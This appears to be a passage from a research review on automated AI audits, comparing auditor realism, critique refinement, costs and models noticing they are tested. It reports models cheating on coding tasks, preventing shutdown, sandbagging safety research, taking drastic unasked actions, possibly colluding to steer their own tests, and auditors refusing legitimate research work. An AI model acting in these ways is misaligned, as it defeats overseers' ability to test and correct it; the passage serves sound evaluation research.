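Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized auditor, a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code. This raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests of whether a model cheats on an impossible programming task. The judge also called audits "too clean" much less often. Haiku and Opus benefited from the library too. Like a source document for a factual question, it supplies details that the auditor would otherwise have to make up.

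But it helped only where the environment was the weak point. In tests where the test-taker could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with the library. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to the new seed raised it to 19.3%. For conversations about sycophancy, giving the auditor examples of real users' messages made no clear difference. The judge tended to mistake real harmful conversations for tests, so conversations on some subjects look like tests however well the auditor writes.

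*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) compares two capable auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. In tests of cheating on coding tasks, judges rated the realism of Grok's scenarios 6.3 and 6.8 out of 10 with two test-takers, while GPT-5.6's scored at least 7.4. Giving Grok access to a real codebase raised its scores to 7.5 and 8.3. The judges agreed only weakly on realism, so these averages are rough.

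Information about the behaviour changed the results much more. Slater and colleagues gave auditors transcripts of the test-taker on a related benchmark, and the average cheating score rose for every auditor and test-taker pair, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase remained when the auditors saw only the benchmark's abstract. The abstract probably gave them ideas for provoking the behaviour, which a stronger model might have thought of unaided. But the effect disappeared when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently.

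### Fooling a model that knows what tests look like

In the experiments with small and mid-sized question writers, a generator could write good enough questions without being as capable as the test-taker. Realism is a different standard, because the model being tested has to find the scenario believable. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured realism by having each test-taker judge its own audits.

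They also tried critique refinement. Before the auditor acts, a copy of the test-taker writes a critique of what looks artificial about the planned action, and the auditor revises it. The copy then picks the more realistic version. The table shows realism win rates with and without critique refinement. The Opus 4.7 auditor went through 11 rounds in sequence, while the Sonnet 4.6 auditor developed four drafts in parallel for two rounds each.

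| Auditor | Test-taker | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% |
| Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 35% |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3% | 11% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

With the same auditor, realism fell from 66% to 3% as the test-taker became more capable. Matching the auditor to the test-taker doesn't solve the problem, since Opus 4.7 recognised its own simulations as tests 97% of the time. Detecting a simulation seems to be much easier than producing a convincing one.

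When Sonnet 4.6 took the test, ordinary audits by Opus 4.7 had a win rate of 12%, compared with 10% for Sonnet 4.6's own audits. The comparison is rough because the seeds and reasoning settings differed slightly between the two sets of runs, but the larger auditor's 2-point advantage was much smaller than the 16 points that critique refinement added to the smaller auditor's score.

Writing more drafts and picking the best barely helped, but sixteen rounds of criticism raised the win rate on a subset of seeds from 9% to 34%. Selection is limited to the drafts the auditor already writes, whereas criticism gives it changes to make. Criticism can also lead the auditor away from the seed. About 9% of GPT-5.5's comments as critic mentioned the purpose of the test, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's, and the audits strayed much further from their seeds when GPT-5.5 was the critic. On ten seeds prone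 to this problem, replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 as critic corrected it.

Giving the auditor less to invent can also make audits more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the test-taker inside real coding-agent software, such as Claude Code, so the auditor no longer had to imitate that software. This raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Gains for the other three test-takers weren't statistically significant. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) goes further by starting each audit from a real coding session, which the auditor then continues over several turns.

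Realism win rates measure what a model can detect when asked. Researchers also count how often models say unprompted, usually in their reasoning, that they may be in a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) combined rewritten seeds with a classifier that sends implausible actions back to the auditor, and together these reduced the rate of such remarks by a median of 47.3% for Claude models. When Opus 4.7 was both auditor and test-taker, critique refinement cut the rate from 19% to under 1%. But Opus 4.7 could pick out 89% of the refined audits when asked to compare them with genuine conversations, so the absence of such remarks is poor evidence that a model has been fooled.

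A more realistic audit can also change which model looks worse. On a subset of about 50 seeds, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.25 for concerning behaviour in ordinary audits, slightly above Sonnet 4.6's 0.23. With critique refinement, Sonnet's score rose to 0.35, while GPT-5.5's fell. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the refined audits replaced blunt harmful requests with gradual, plausible ones, which Sonnet was more likely to go along with. GPT-5.5 had scored badly partly because it took drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, which the refined audits no longer provoked. The original gap could be chance, but the opposite shifts show that the refined audits measured different behaviour from the ordinary ones.

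Making tests more realistic can also make their results harder to interpret. Anthropic's changes to Petri often hid the opportunity to misbehave among routine details, and some of the tested models missed it. Their scores for taking drastic action unasked then fell, but this may be because they never noticed the opportunity.

### The cost of frontier auditors

A full Petri run is much more expensive than a set of exam questions. With 170 seeds and up to 30 turns each, the auditor may act 5,100 times for a single test-taker, and it rereads the conversation before every action. If each turn adds one unit of text, the auditor reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 units over 30 turns, but 120 over 15. Halving the length cuts the reading by about three quarters, although the cost falls by less because providers discount repeated text.

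Critique refinement with four drafts and two rounds each takes 31 model calls, where an ordinary turn takes one. The auditor produces 12 pieces of writing, and the test-taker makes 19 critiques or comparisons. A cheaper auditor would lower only part of the cost, because the critic is a copy of the test-taker, which may be an expensive frontier model.

Few companies supply suitable models. The auditors in the Petri experiments came from Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. A supplier can withdraw a model, as happened to Qwen-Plus, or restrict what researchers do with it. Some Petri seeds require the user to write the beginning of a model's reply, which many providers no longer allow. Meridian Labs warns that providers may also block accounts that generate too many harmful requests.

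Frontier models sometimes refuse to write sensitive material. In Slater and colleagues' tests of whether agents follow harmful instructions, the provider flagged GPT-5.6's requests as a possible cybersecurity risk and refused them in two of three conditions. The refusals stopped when the auditor had a real codebase. The researchers had to leave GPT-5.6 out of that analysis. They had also planned to use Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it refused so often that they replaced it with three open models, whose behaviour scores agreed moderately well.

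A generator's refusals can make the tested model look safer than it is. For example, a test might have 50 mild scenarios, in which the model misbehaves 10% of the time, and 50 severe ones, in which it misbehaves 40% of the time, for an overall rate of 25%. If the generator refuses to write 30 of the severe scenarios, the measured rate falls to 19%. A less capable generator that writes all 100 scenarios could give a more accurate result.

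Bloom reduces refusals by reminding the model at each stage what the test is for. Slater and colleagues included Grok 4.5 partly because it has fewer guardrails. A researcher may therefore prefer a somewhat weaker auditor that is less likely to refuse.

Because so few companies supply the models, a model is often tested by one from the same family. In Kissane and colleagues' main experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the test-taker and the judge. This carries the usual risk of self-bias, and a shared blind spot could also keep the auditor from thinking of a situation in which both models would misbehave. They checked for one related problem by auditing Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 with the same auditor. Judges from both families rated the two sets of audits about equally realistic, but each set had only ten audits. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* has a more general safeguard, using two auditors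 and three judges from three companies in all.

Critique refinement gives the tested model even more influence over its own test, since a copy of it criticises the scenario and chooses the final version. A model could use this influence to pass by steering the auditor towards harmless situations or leaving clues that the scenario is a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this in the models' reasoning, but they didn't specifically look for collusion.

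### Capability is not willingness

When a model refuses, the researcher at least knows that something is missing, but a model may also do the work badly without saying so. One of the odd traits that Gupta and colleagues planted was research sandbagging, or secretly doing worse work on AI safety research. According to Bloom's automatic report, Claude showed this behaviour in 14% of the scenarios even without the planted trait, as a subtle drop in quality rather than an open refusal.

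That figure comes from simulated tasks scored by a model, and it doesn't show that Claude writes worse safety evaluations. But if a generator did hold back in this way, its results on ordinary tasks would overstate how well it writes safety tests. The problem could be hard to detect, because a scenario that gives the test-taker no real chance to misbehave produces a low score, just as a good scenario does when the test-taker is safe.

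Researchers can tell the two apart using Gupta and colleagues' models with planted traits. If a generator's scenarios fail to expose a planted trait, the generator is unsuitable, whether it lacks the ability or is deliberately underperforming. The check works only if the generator can't distinguish the planted cases from the real ones, because a model that underperforms selectively could write good scenarios whenever a case looks like a check.
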